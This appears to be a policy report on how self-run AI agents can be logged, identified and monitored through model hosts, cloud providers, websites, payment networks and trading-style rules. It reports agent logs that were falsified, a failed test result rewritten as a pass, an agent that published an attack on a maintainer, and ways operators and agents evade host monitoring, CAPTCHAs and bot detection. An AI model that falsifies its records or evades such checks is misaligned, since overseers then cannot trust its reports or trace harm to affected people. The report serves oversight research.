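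A second record, made by a separate program running between the agent software and the model, worked much better. The program copied everything that passed between them and noted which processes ran and which files changed. Comparing this record with aider's own log exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with rules the researchers had fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

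Zhao proves that no improvement to the agent's own log can replace the second record. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent, and offers the agent's log as evidence. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent an unapproved email without recording it, so no rule applied to that log alone can confirm the claim, however strong the log's signatures are. A single email that appears in the mail server's log but not in a complete list of approvals is enough to refute the claim.

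One weakness of the EU's postponed logging duties for high-risk systems is that they require automatic recording but, as Zhao notes, do not specify which records would settle a claim. A company that uses an agent to rank job applicants could meet the duty with a log that only the agent writes.

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator who runs the second recorder is honest. That is reasonable for a company checking software it did not write, but not for an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who could delete both records. In that case, the second record has to come from another party.

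### China's advice to OpenClaw users

The Chinese government has told people who run their own agents to keep logs. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports that the National Vulnerability Database, part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw on 11 March 2026. An English version from GMT8 Press ends with "Do not disable detailed logging and audit functions." It also advises firms that use OpenClaw in their offices to keep complete operation logs, and recommends auditing the whole process when an agent trades financial assets.

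The rest is mostly ordinary security advice. Users should install the latest official version, keep the agent off the open internet, give it as few permissions as possible, and require a person to confirm important actions such as deleting files. They should not run it from an administrator account or install add-ons that ask for passwords.

In the same week, the central government gave state-run enterprises and agencies a stricter warning against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint that cited people familiar with the matter. The central bank also called for a "proactive yet prudent" approach to AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. These steps were not part of a general campaign against the software, since a district of Shenzhen was consulting at the time on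 subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for OpenClaw developers.

The national computer emergency centre and a cybersecurity association issued more guidance on 22 March. Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that the guidance addressed cloud providers and developers as well as users. It advised ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine, according to Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026).

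The logging advice mainly helps operators, who will want to know what happened if someone hijacks their agent. It is much less useful to investigators. The March text does not ask private users to give anyone else a copy or hash of their logs, and it sets no penalty for switching logging off. Someone who uses an agent to harass people can ignore the advice or delete the log afterwards.

### What model hosts can record and stop

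A model host can supply a record that the operator cannot alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 calls that their agents made to one hosted model. Every copy matched the researchers' own outside record byte for byte, and checking the agents' logs against the provider's copies instead of that record gave the same findings in all 84 runs.

Such a record shows what the agent software sent the model, which may be false. In another test, the researchers had the software change a failed result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The host's copy would have contained the same false result. The separate recorder on the agent's own machine showed that the result was false, because it had logged that the test program ended with an error.

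Hosts can also intervene while an agent is working. They can screen prompts for signs of fraud or hacking, cap an account's usage, refuse to answer, or close the account. Chan and colleagues suggest that a host could also watch for signs of unusual influence, such as an agent starting many sub-agents. These checks can work well against careless operators and models that act in unintended ways. They are weaker against a determined operator, because closing an account cuts the agent off from one model but leaves its memory, instructions and other accounts in place.

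Many customers do not want the host to keep their prompts. Chan and colleagues reviewed companies' terms in 2023 and early 2024 and found that some companies offered business customers hosted models without logging, usually while still screening requests for abuse. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Microsoft's terms also let some customers turn off safety filters.

Such promises are reasonable, since the translator's prompts contain other people's contracts. But if a victim complains a month later, the host may have only the billing record and whatever its automatic checks flagged at the time. A host could keep a hash and the time of each request instead of the text. It could then check whether a prompt in the operator's log was genuine, and count the hashes to see whether the log omitted any prompts. This would help an honest operator prove that its log was complete, at least for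 that host, but if the operator had destroyed the log, an investigator could not learn the content of the prompts from the hashes.

Operators who use several hosts are harder to monitor, but how much harder depends on how they divide the work. If an operator switches hosts halfway through a task, the new host often receives much of what the old one saw, because the agent software resends the relevant history. Giving each host a separate task hides more. For example, an operator running a scam on grieving families could use one host's model to collect names from funeral notices, a second host's to draft a polite letter about an unpaid bill, and a third's to answer questions about bank transfers. Each request has innocent uses, and only someone who saw all three would recognise the scam.

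When an operator spreads its requests across several hosts, the hosts can reconstruct its activity only by sharing information and recognising that the requests came from the same operator. Chan and colleagues propose using agent identifiers to connect the activity of several agents, but the operator of a self-run agent can use a different identifier with each host. Payment details might link the requests better, but competing companies would then be exchanging data about millions of innocent customers.

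In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note that when a business runs an open-weight model on rented servers, some company still receives and processes the usage data. They expect this data to become difficult to collect when businesses and private citizens use their own hardware, because there are then many small, scattered hosts.

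### Customer checks for rented computers

An operator who runs an open-weight model on a rented server still needs an account with a cloud provider. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States require cloud providers to verify large customers' identities, as banks do. Providers would also keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips from them.

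Egan and Heim base their case on two facts about renting chips. Cloud providers already count chip-hours for billing and can use them to estimate a customer's total computation, so they can find their heaviest users without reading anyone's data. Providers can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export.

Egan and Heim's proposal concerned the training of the most advanced models, and they left the running of finished models for later work. A footnote discusses a case closer to agents, a hypothetical AI system that spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power. Checking that every customer is a real person or company would make it harder for such a system to do so.

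Heim developed the idea with other researchers in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which treats cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. The paper lists technical methods including compute accounting, which adds up how much computing power a customer uses, and workload classification, which tries to determine what kind of job the customer is running.

A cloud provider can often tell from usage patterns whether a customer is training a large model or running one, without opening the customer's files. Training usually keeps many chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load on a model that answers requests rises and falls with demand. Distinguishing an agent from a chatbot is much harder, because both send text to the model and get text back. If the agent software runs on the same server as the model, connections to many outside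 websites may suggest an agent. If it runs on the operator's laptop, the provider sees only requests from one address.

Chan and colleagues suggest that when a provider notices a very large deployment, it could ask the customer for proof of measures such as identifiers and logs. The provider would then need usage data only to identify which customers to ask, but it would still need a way to check their answers.

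In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed narrower customer checks that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. No final rule appears to have followed. The proposal would have done little about self-run agents, since it concerned foreign customers and its AI provisions dealt with training.

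Export controls have since added customer checks. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes conditions for selling certain Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Exporters must explain how the buyer screens its own customers and list intended remote users in several countries.

### The chip rule of November 2026

A wider rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from renting abroad the American chips they cannot freely buy.

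The rule requires a licence when covered chips serve a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share their work. It also applies if a centre takes on restricted customers after buying the chips. Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

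To comply with US export rules on remote access to advanced computing, the industry has to know its customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must obtain records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If a centre refuses to answer, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling. The rules also cover access through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that they cover remote access used to train or supply models for a restricted company.

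The rule may face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The agency also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

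The rule shows that a government can make data centres ask about their customers and can define that duty by computing capacity. It was not written with agents in mind, and it does not affect a hobbyist who rents one server. Whether a similar duty could cover self-run agents depends on how much computing capacity they need.

### How many agents fit on one machine

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nvidia reported in 2025 that its GeForce RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, could write up to 256 tokens per second with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. DeepSeek reported the same year that each eight-GPU server running its much larger V3 and R1 models averaged about 14,800 tokens per second when writing, or 73,700 when reading.

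Agents read much more than they write, because their software resends instructions, history and web pages at every step. Suppose an agent reads 20 tokens for each one it writes. Each second of DeepSeek's server time then produces

*1 ÷ (1/14,800 + 20/73,700) ≈ 2,950 written tokens,*

or about a fifth of the original speed. The table assumes the same reduction for the desktop. It counts two invented kinds of agent. A busy one writes 10 tokens every second, day and night. An occasional one writes 50,000 tokens a day, enough for more than 30 articles as long as the attack on Scott Shambaugh, though it would use many of those tokens for planning.

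| | Desktop with one gaming card | Rented eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small (gpt-oss-20b) | Large (DeepSeek V3 or R1) |
| Published writing speed, tokens per second | Up to 256 | About 14,800 |
| Speed after allowing for reading | About 51 | About 2,950 |
| Busy agents | 5 | 295 |
| Occasional agents | 88 | 5,100 |

These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. A desktop gets more done when it serves several agents at once, and less when each agent works with long documents. DeepSeek spread its models across many servers with carefully tuned software, which a lone operator would struggle to match. Newer chips would raise the numbers in both columns.

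### Where to set a threshold

The chip rule's limit of about 750 chips equals about 94 eight-GPU servers, which by the same estimate could run some 28,000 busy agents or 480,000 occasional ones. A customer-check rule with that limit might catch an attempt to flood a country's social media during an election, but it would miss someone running a thousand scam agents, which would need only 0.2 to 3.5 servers.

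A threshold of one eight-GPU server would cover some of those scams, but also many universities and start-ups. That may be acceptable if providers only have to verify a customer's name, since a business that rents such a server usually has a contract and an invoice anyway. Requiring every such customer to prove how it logs its agents would be much harder to justify. Governments could require an identity check for customers renting one server and questions about agents only for those renting, say, ten or more.

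For agents, it makes more sense to count the chips a customer uses at one time, much as the chip rule does, than to count total operations, as Egan and Heim proposed. Counting total operations suits training, which ends, but even a harmless agent will eventually pass any threshold if it runs for years.

Operators can stay below any threshold by spreading their rentals over several accounts or companies. Egan and Heim recognised this risk and called for providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. Counting chips also fails to detect an operator who rents a tiny server for the agent software and buys the model's replies from a host. Only the host can measure that deployment, by counting the tokens each account uses.

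### Small and home deployments

None of these checks cover people who run a few agents on their own hardware. This is a decisive objection for harms that take only one agent, such as harassing a volunteer or defrauding a pensioner. By the estimate above, an ordinary gaming computer could run dozens of agents. A capacity threshold low enough to include that computer would also include millions of people who use similar computers to play games.

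The objection has less force against harms that require many agents. An operator who wants 100,000 agents that run only occasionally needs about 20 rented servers. Running them at home would take more than 1,100 desktops, with roughly $2.8 million of graphics cards at $2,500 each, and the agents would use a weaker model. A well-funded group could still buy the desktops or hijack other people's computers, but either is more work than opening a cloud account under a false name.

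This advantage may shrink because the models that fit on a gaming graphics card are improving quickly. Work that needs a rented server this year may need only a desktop next year. Strict logging rules could speed up the move to local models, since customers who don't want a host to store their prompts can run a model themselves. The host then can't screen their requests either.

Customer checks and host monitoring are therefore worth considering for large deployments and for operators who want the best models and are not trying to hide.

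## Websites, tools and payment services as points of enforcement

An agent on a home computer may be out of reach of model hosts and cloud providers, but it still needs somebody else's system to buy something, post a comment or move money. The owner of that system could refuse any agent that doesn't present an identifier, which would give operators a reason to attach one. Nobody would have to inspect the operator's computer, and the same rule would apply to both OpenClaw on a laptop and a platform's agent.

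The argument depends on four premises:

- Agents need the service, and their operators can't easily get the same result elsewhere.
- The service can tell agents from people. If it can't, an agent without an identifier can pass as a person.
- The law allows the service to refuse.
- Refusing costs less than the harm it prevents.

### Which actions need a service

How much an agent needs a particular service depends on what its operator wants to do.

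| Action | Whose system the agent needs | Can the operator go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer money | A bank or payment firm | Not easily, since other banks make similar checks; cryptocurrency is a partial way round |
| Buy goods | A shop and a payment firm | Usually, but not for tickets to one particular concert |
| Comment on a software project | The site that hosts the project | No, if the aim is to reach its maintainers there |
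| Publish an attack on someone | Any web host, or the operator's own computer | Yes |
| Break into a computer | The victim's | The question doesn't arise, because an intruder never asks for access |

If GitHub had required an identifier tied to a person, MJ Rathbun would have needed one to propose its change to matplotlib or to link to its attack from the closed proposal. But publishing the attack required only a web page, and an operator who finds one host too strict can use another or serve the page from home.

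The condition is easiest to apply where a service has a separate interface for agents. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, list companies that offer one through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for agents to call outside tools. Brave offers search this way, Shopify offers shopping, and Stripe and PayPal offer payments. A service with such an interface usually issues a key to an account holder, so it can identify whose agent is calling and doesn't need to detect agents. But an operator who doesn't want to register can send the agent to the ordinary website instead, as long as that works for agents too.

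Xu and Li worry, conversely, that simple scripts will flood the entry points meant for agents. They propose a puzzle that is easy for language models but hard for scripts. The service fills a story template with random names and values, asks a question about the story, and checks the reply against its own computed answer. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, using 1,647 tokens on average. A correct answer is evidence that a language model took part, but it gives no information about who runs the model.

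### What the traffic figures count

Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* cites Cloudflare data in which bots account for more than half of all web traffic. It also cites the security company Human Security, which found that traffic from AI scrapers grew by 597% between January and December 2025, and all AI-driven traffic by 187% that year.

AI bots are a much smaller group than bots in general. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites a Cloudflare figure that puts them at 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025, including crawlers that collect training data and programs that fetch pages for chatbots. None of these figures separates out self-run agents, and an agent that drives an ordinary browser over a home connection may well be counted as a human visitor. So nobody knows what share of a typical site's visits comes from such agents, and how well detection works depends heavily on that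 share.

### How well websites can recognise agents

Some agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, identify themselves by signing their requests. But Wang and colleagues report that Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern, four of the seven agents they studied, do not take part in Web Bot Auth. A service that wants to refuse unidentified agents therefore has to recognise them by other means.

A website can compare three kinds of signal to identify AI agents. The network connection reveals the visitor's address and how its software sets up encryption. A script on the page can read the browser's properties, such as its version, screen size and fonts. The same script can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Researchers collect these signals from visits whose origin they know, train a classifier on most of them, and test it on the rest.

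Wang and colleagues did this with a website that offered flight booking, shopping and a forum, and Xu and Li did it with three shopping tasks. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses pages built to test how a visitor handles oddities, such as a button that appears only when the mouse hovers over it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) uses nine websites with different defences and includes OpenClaw among its agents. The table gives some results as F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right. A perfect score is 1.

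| Study | Software tested | People | Result with all signals | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents, 1,000 runs each | 56 students | F1 of 1.00 | On a task absent from training: 0.93 to 0.97, or 0.63 to 0.80 from behaviour alone |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents and 3 crawlers, 30 runs each | 30, on the researchers' laptop | 100% accuracy on complete sessions | F1 a little over 0.60 after three requests |
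| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents and 6 simpler tools | The researchers, on two laptops | 99.3% accuracy | 59.6% from the network address alone, 45.4% from encryption settings alone |
| Xu and Li | 3 agent and 6 bot set-ups | 12 | 95.8% accuracy on average | Confused agents with simple bots |

Agents are easiest to identify by their behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' study, an agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked, while a person's moved along a continuous curve. People also held keys down longer and typed less evenly than agents, and several agents pasted their text instead of typing it.

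But the high scores come from favourable conditions. The operator of a real website doesn't know in advance which pages an agent will visit or what it will do there, so Wang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar tasks are a better guide than their perfect score. Kang and colleagues' early results matter for a news site, because a visitor who wants one article may leave before the classifier has enough data. The human samples are also narrow. Fayolle and colleagues' human visits all came from two Linux machines, so they don't show how the method would classify someone on an old phone.

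Self-run agents are harder to recognise than hosted ones. Fayolle and colleagues found that agents on a local machine share their owner's IP address and usually the owner's browser, so websites can tell them from a person only by finer details of the browser. Websites can often recognise an agent in the cloud by a data centre's IP address or an odd configuration. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported the same unusual screen size.

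Defences that websites can readily install do much worse than the researchers' classifiers. OpenClaw got past every one that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop software) and two combinations of defences. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of their seven agents still completed all the tasks. Kang and colleagues cite research in which only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites actively blocked AI crawlers.

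An operator can also try to disguise an agent, for instance by changing what its browser reports or making it act more slowly. At present this often backfires. Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" settings made some agents easier to spot because they created contradictions between signals. This is unlikely to last, since developers can remove the contradictions once they know about them. Kang and colleagues accept that their method could not identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

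A site may be able to identify the model driving an agent. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded 14 models as they searched Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, and identified the model with an F1 score of up to 0.96. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they moved the models to different agent software, but recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81 when they trained the classifier on both programs. A service could use this method to detect that an agent's card names the wrong model. The researchers study it mainly as a danger, because a malicious page that identifies the model can choose an attack known to work on it.

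### False alarms when agents are rare

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms if agents are rare. Suppose a site receives a million visits, of which 1,000 come from agents, and its test catches 99% of visits by agents and wrongly flags 1% of visits by people. The test flags 990 visits by agents and 9,990 by people, so only about 9% of the 10,980 flagged visits come from agents.

| Agents in a million visits | People wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | Human visits flagged | Share of flags that are agents |
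|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

The problem shrinks as agents become more common, so a test that is useless today could become useful without any improvement. A lower error rate would also help, but the studies are too small to show that anyone has achieved one. Xu and Li's classifiers recognised all 24 human visits in their test, but at the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Wang and colleagues tested on roughly 109 human sessions, which gives an upper limit of about 2.7%. To show that a test wrongly flags no more than one person in a thousand, researchers would need some 3,000 human visits without a mistake, preferably each from a different person.

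Sites would probably mistake some people for agents more often than others. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability leaves no curved mouse track, and a password manager fills in a form much as some agents do. A site that refused such visitors would shut out the same people repeatedly.

Using a flag to trigger a second check would be safer. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 980 agents and 100 people would fail both checks, so 91% of those refused would be agents. Real checks are seldom independent, because the same unusual browser may cause a person to fail both.

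For risky actions, a service can require the same proof from everyone instead of trying to detect agents. A bank that confirms each large transfer with the account holder doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent filled in the form. The drawback is that people have to identify themselves too, which is reasonable for a bank transfer but much less so for reading a newspaper.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

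The main American case on whether a shop can keep AI agents out concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity that runs on the customer's own computer. Comet's optional Assistant can shop on request. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. According to National Law Review, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release not to use its AI products in the Amazon store. Perplexity nevertheless chose not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it.

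Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Mondaq's summary, the complaint alleges that the Assistant logged in to customers' accounts, made requests that looked like ordinary browsing, continued after several demands to stop, and passed private account information to Perplexity. The Indian Express reports that Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that can't see Amazon's advertising.

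Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) dates the first ruling to 9 March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to prove that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission, even though the customers had given theirs. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

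Perplexity argued on appeal that an agent sent to shop acts no differently from a person who visits the same site with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser's autofill function, which enters an address on the user's behalf. According to Martinez and colleagues, Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the store, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's own.

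The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so someone else must have accessed Amazon's computers. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed the site, because the customer's browser had connected to Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never had. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

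The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal law in favour of the accused. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break the law. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), which quotes the opinion, reports that on 10 September the court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider.

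The dispute continues, because the appeal concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, and Amazon has amended its suit. Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) reported that the trial judge suggested at a hearing on 20 November that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. The judge has since cut parts of the suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported on 1 December.

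### What a service can still do about a local agent

The August ruling does not require Amazon to admit agents. Senator Warner's draft might, but it is not law. Amazon can still try to detect and block agents. The court decided only that Amazon probably could not use the hacking laws against Perplexity on these facts. It expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

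The result depended on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) considers why the outcome could differ if an AI company's servers connected directly to the shop. A platform that runs the whole agent in its own data centre connects this way, so the ruling protects it less than it protects Perplexity.

If someone runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model at home, no company's server is involved, so under the court's reasoning the operator is clearly the one who accesses the site. The software's developer faces less legal risk than Perplexity because it sends no instructions while the agent works. The operator faces more, since there is nobody else to hold responsible.

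Goldman asks what legal risk the ruling leaves for users. The most obvious is a contract claim, since customers accept Amazon's terms when they open an account, and Amazon knows their names. In practice, Amazon would probably close the account, because suing a customer over an agent's small purchase would cost far more than any damages. A site without accounts has a weaker claim, because it would have to show that the operator agreed to its terms, and the agent may have skipped them without the operator ever seeing them.

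A service could also sue for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone's property, including a computer. This claim fits a scraper that slows a server down much better than an agent that reads ten pages. Goldman sees a dilemma. If the law backs every site owner's stated wishes, people risk liability unless they check the terms of each site they visit. If it doesn't, a company that has clearly refused agents has little legal support.

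The hacking laws may still apply to an operator who carries on after the service has personally told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had refused it permission in writing. The August ruling distinguished that earlier case without overturning it, but the court's concern about turning ordinary shoppers into criminals would count in the operator's favour.

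### Payments

Banks and card companies already check who their customers are, so requiring a name adds least at the point of payment. The card networks have begun to check the agent as well. Mastercard announced its Agent Pay programme in April 2025, and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol that October. Under both, a company registers its shopping agent with the network, and the agent signs its requests to shops much as in Web Bot Auth. The shop can then check that the network recognises the agent. Mastercard also replaces the card number with a token that it can tie to a particular agent.

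Both schemes were designed for companies that offer agents to many customers. The freelance translator who runs OpenClaw has no such company to handle registration. The translator can let the agent type a card number into a shop's ordinary checkout page, and the bank will see a normal card payment.

The bank may still ask for confirmation, because European law requires a second proof of identity, such as approval in a phone app, for most online payments. An agent can't give that approval unless its owner has also handed over control of the phone. The check links the payment to a person without revealing that an agent was involved, but identifying the person matters more for tracing a fraud. Google's payment protocol would add a signed authorisation for the exact purchase as evidence of what the person had agreed to.

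Rules for agents that make payments would do little to stop scams run by agents, because the victim usually makes the payment, often in person and from a genuine account, while the agent only writes the messages. The useful check is on the account that receives the money. Banks also verify the holders of those accounts, but criminals often get around this by using other people's accounts.

### When refusing is worth the cost

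With the numbers from the base-rate example, refusing every flagged visit makes sense only if

*990 × average harm per agent visit > 9,990 × cost of turning away one person.*

For blocking to be worthwhile, the average agent would have to do the site about ten times as much harm as losing a human visitor does. This would seldom be true for a newspaper, which loses very little advertising income when an agent reads an article but might lose a subscriber when it turns a reader away.

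Most agents are also harmless. If only one in a hundred does harm, the test catches about 10 harmful agents and flags some 10,970 harmless visitors, counting people and agents together. The ratio of false to correct flags rises from ten to about 1,100. A bank could still justify asking flagged customers to confirm a transfer. If confirming takes a minute of a customer's time, worth say €0.50, the check pays for itself once the average fraud exceeds about €550. The same calculation would not justify refusing 10,970 harmless customers outright.

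Some publishers have decided to block almost everything anyway. Digiday reports that the magazine publisher People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 user-agent strings to more than 30,000, which stops tens of millions of scrapes a day. Lindsay Van Kirk, an executive there, knows that some scrapers still get in and says the goal is friction. Scraping is less profitable when each page takes two seconds longer or the scraper has to pay for a route through home connections. This is a sound strategy against industrial scraping, where small delays and fees add up over millions of pages, but it would have little effect on one person's agent.

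Refusing agents can harm the public as well as the site. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in the appeal, and the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) points to journalism and research that depend on automated tools. If Perplexity is right about the advertising, Amazon's motives were also mixed. A shop that is allowed to refuse any agent can refuse one for comparing prices well, and customers may be left with only the agents that large services approve.

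Blocking by label also gives operators a reason to leave the label off, as Perplexity did. When Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's controls, the controls completely stopped only Manus, which Cloudflare lists in its directory of verified bots. The researchers think the block probably worked because Manus identified itself. A service that wants self-run agents to carry identifiers would have to treat identified agents better than unidentified ones, for example by letting them load more pages or skip CAPTCHAs.

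## How identification rules have worked for trading algorithms and drones

Financial and aviation regulators already make people identify machines they run themselves. A private investor can write a program that trades shares from a home computer, and a hobbyist can build a drone. No platform runs either machine, so the rules for them give some idea of what would happen if governments required self-run agents to carry identifiers.

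AI governance researchers have briefly compared AI agents with trading algorithms. Chan and colleagues note that regulators already oversee these automated programs, and suggest that regulators may need more information to deal with harms from agents. They also cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms fell into a destabilising feedback loop, as an example of what interacting agents could do. The closer comparisons below, with order codes, Indian registration and drones, are not based on their work.

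### Algorithm codes on European exchanges

MiFID II, an EU directive on financial markets, has applied since 3 January 2018, along with a companion regulation and technical standards. One standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2016), lists what an exchange or other trading venue must record about every order. Only member firms can send orders to the venue, so everyone else must go through one. The record identifies firms by a 20-character code, people by a national identification number, and algorithms by a code of up to 50 characters.

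The table shows how the main entries, as the Commission adopted them, would apply to a bank's own algorithm and to a program that a freelance translator writes at home and connects to a broker.

| Entry in the venue's record | Bank's algorithm, trading for the bank | Translator's program, trading through a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that sent the order | The bank | The broker |
| Client | Blank, because there is no client | The translator's national ID |
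| Who decided to trade | The algorithm's code | Blank |
| Who was responsible for execution | A person or algorithm at the bank | A person or algorithm at the broker |

The translator's program has no code because the third entry covers only decisions made inside the member firm. The EU record therefore identifies the person behind a self-run program but not the program itself, though the person's identity is more useful in most investigations.

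The client's number also stays the same across firms, so regulators can combine the orders of someone who trades through several. An operator who divides an agent's work among several model hosts leaves no such common number. However, the trading record names only the member firm's direct client. If the translator's broker is not a member and passes the order to a firm that is, the venue records the broker as the client, and an investigator has to ask the broker for the translator's name.

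The venue records all this itself, with a time and a sequence number for each event, and keeps a code even for orders it rejects. Traders cannot change this record by deleting their own files, so investigators have an outside record of the kind they usually lack for AI agents.

Some firms let clients send orders directly to a venue under the firm's membership. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority, explains that the firm must ensure these clients follow the rules. If the client is not a regulated investment firm, the firm providing access bears full responsibility. It must check every order before it reaches the venue, even if the client has its own checks, and the client may not alter the firm's checks. Researchers have proposed much lighter customer checks for cloud providers.

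After eight years of the system, it is still hard to count algorithms consistently. ESMA warns that without a shared definition of an algorithm, firms may fail to report some of theirs. A firm may also treat its trading in many markets as one strategy, or claim to have thousands of strategies. This makes it hard for supervisors to tell which strategy was responsible for abusive trading when several algorithms run at once. ESMA's answer is to define a strategy by its objective, such as making a market in certain shares, and to require that it produce trading behaviour that others can observe and distinguish. By this definition, the translator would have one agent for quotes and another for unpaid invoices, however many programs and helpers each used.

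ESMA also expects firms to approve and record every material change to an algorithm, including retraining a machine-learning component, and to watch for small adjustments that add up to a large one. An agent that rewrites its own instructions raises the same problem, but a lone operator doesn't have a trading firm's compliance staff to keep such records.

The evidence on whether firms comply is mixed. In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators examined the checks firms make before sending orders. Most firms had built these checks into their trading, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

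### India's threshold for home-made algorithms

India's rules deal with private investors much more directly. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), already let institutions trade by algorithm, and private investors increasingly wanted to do the same. SEBI's circular of 4 February, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), sets out how private investors may connect a program to their broker's systems.

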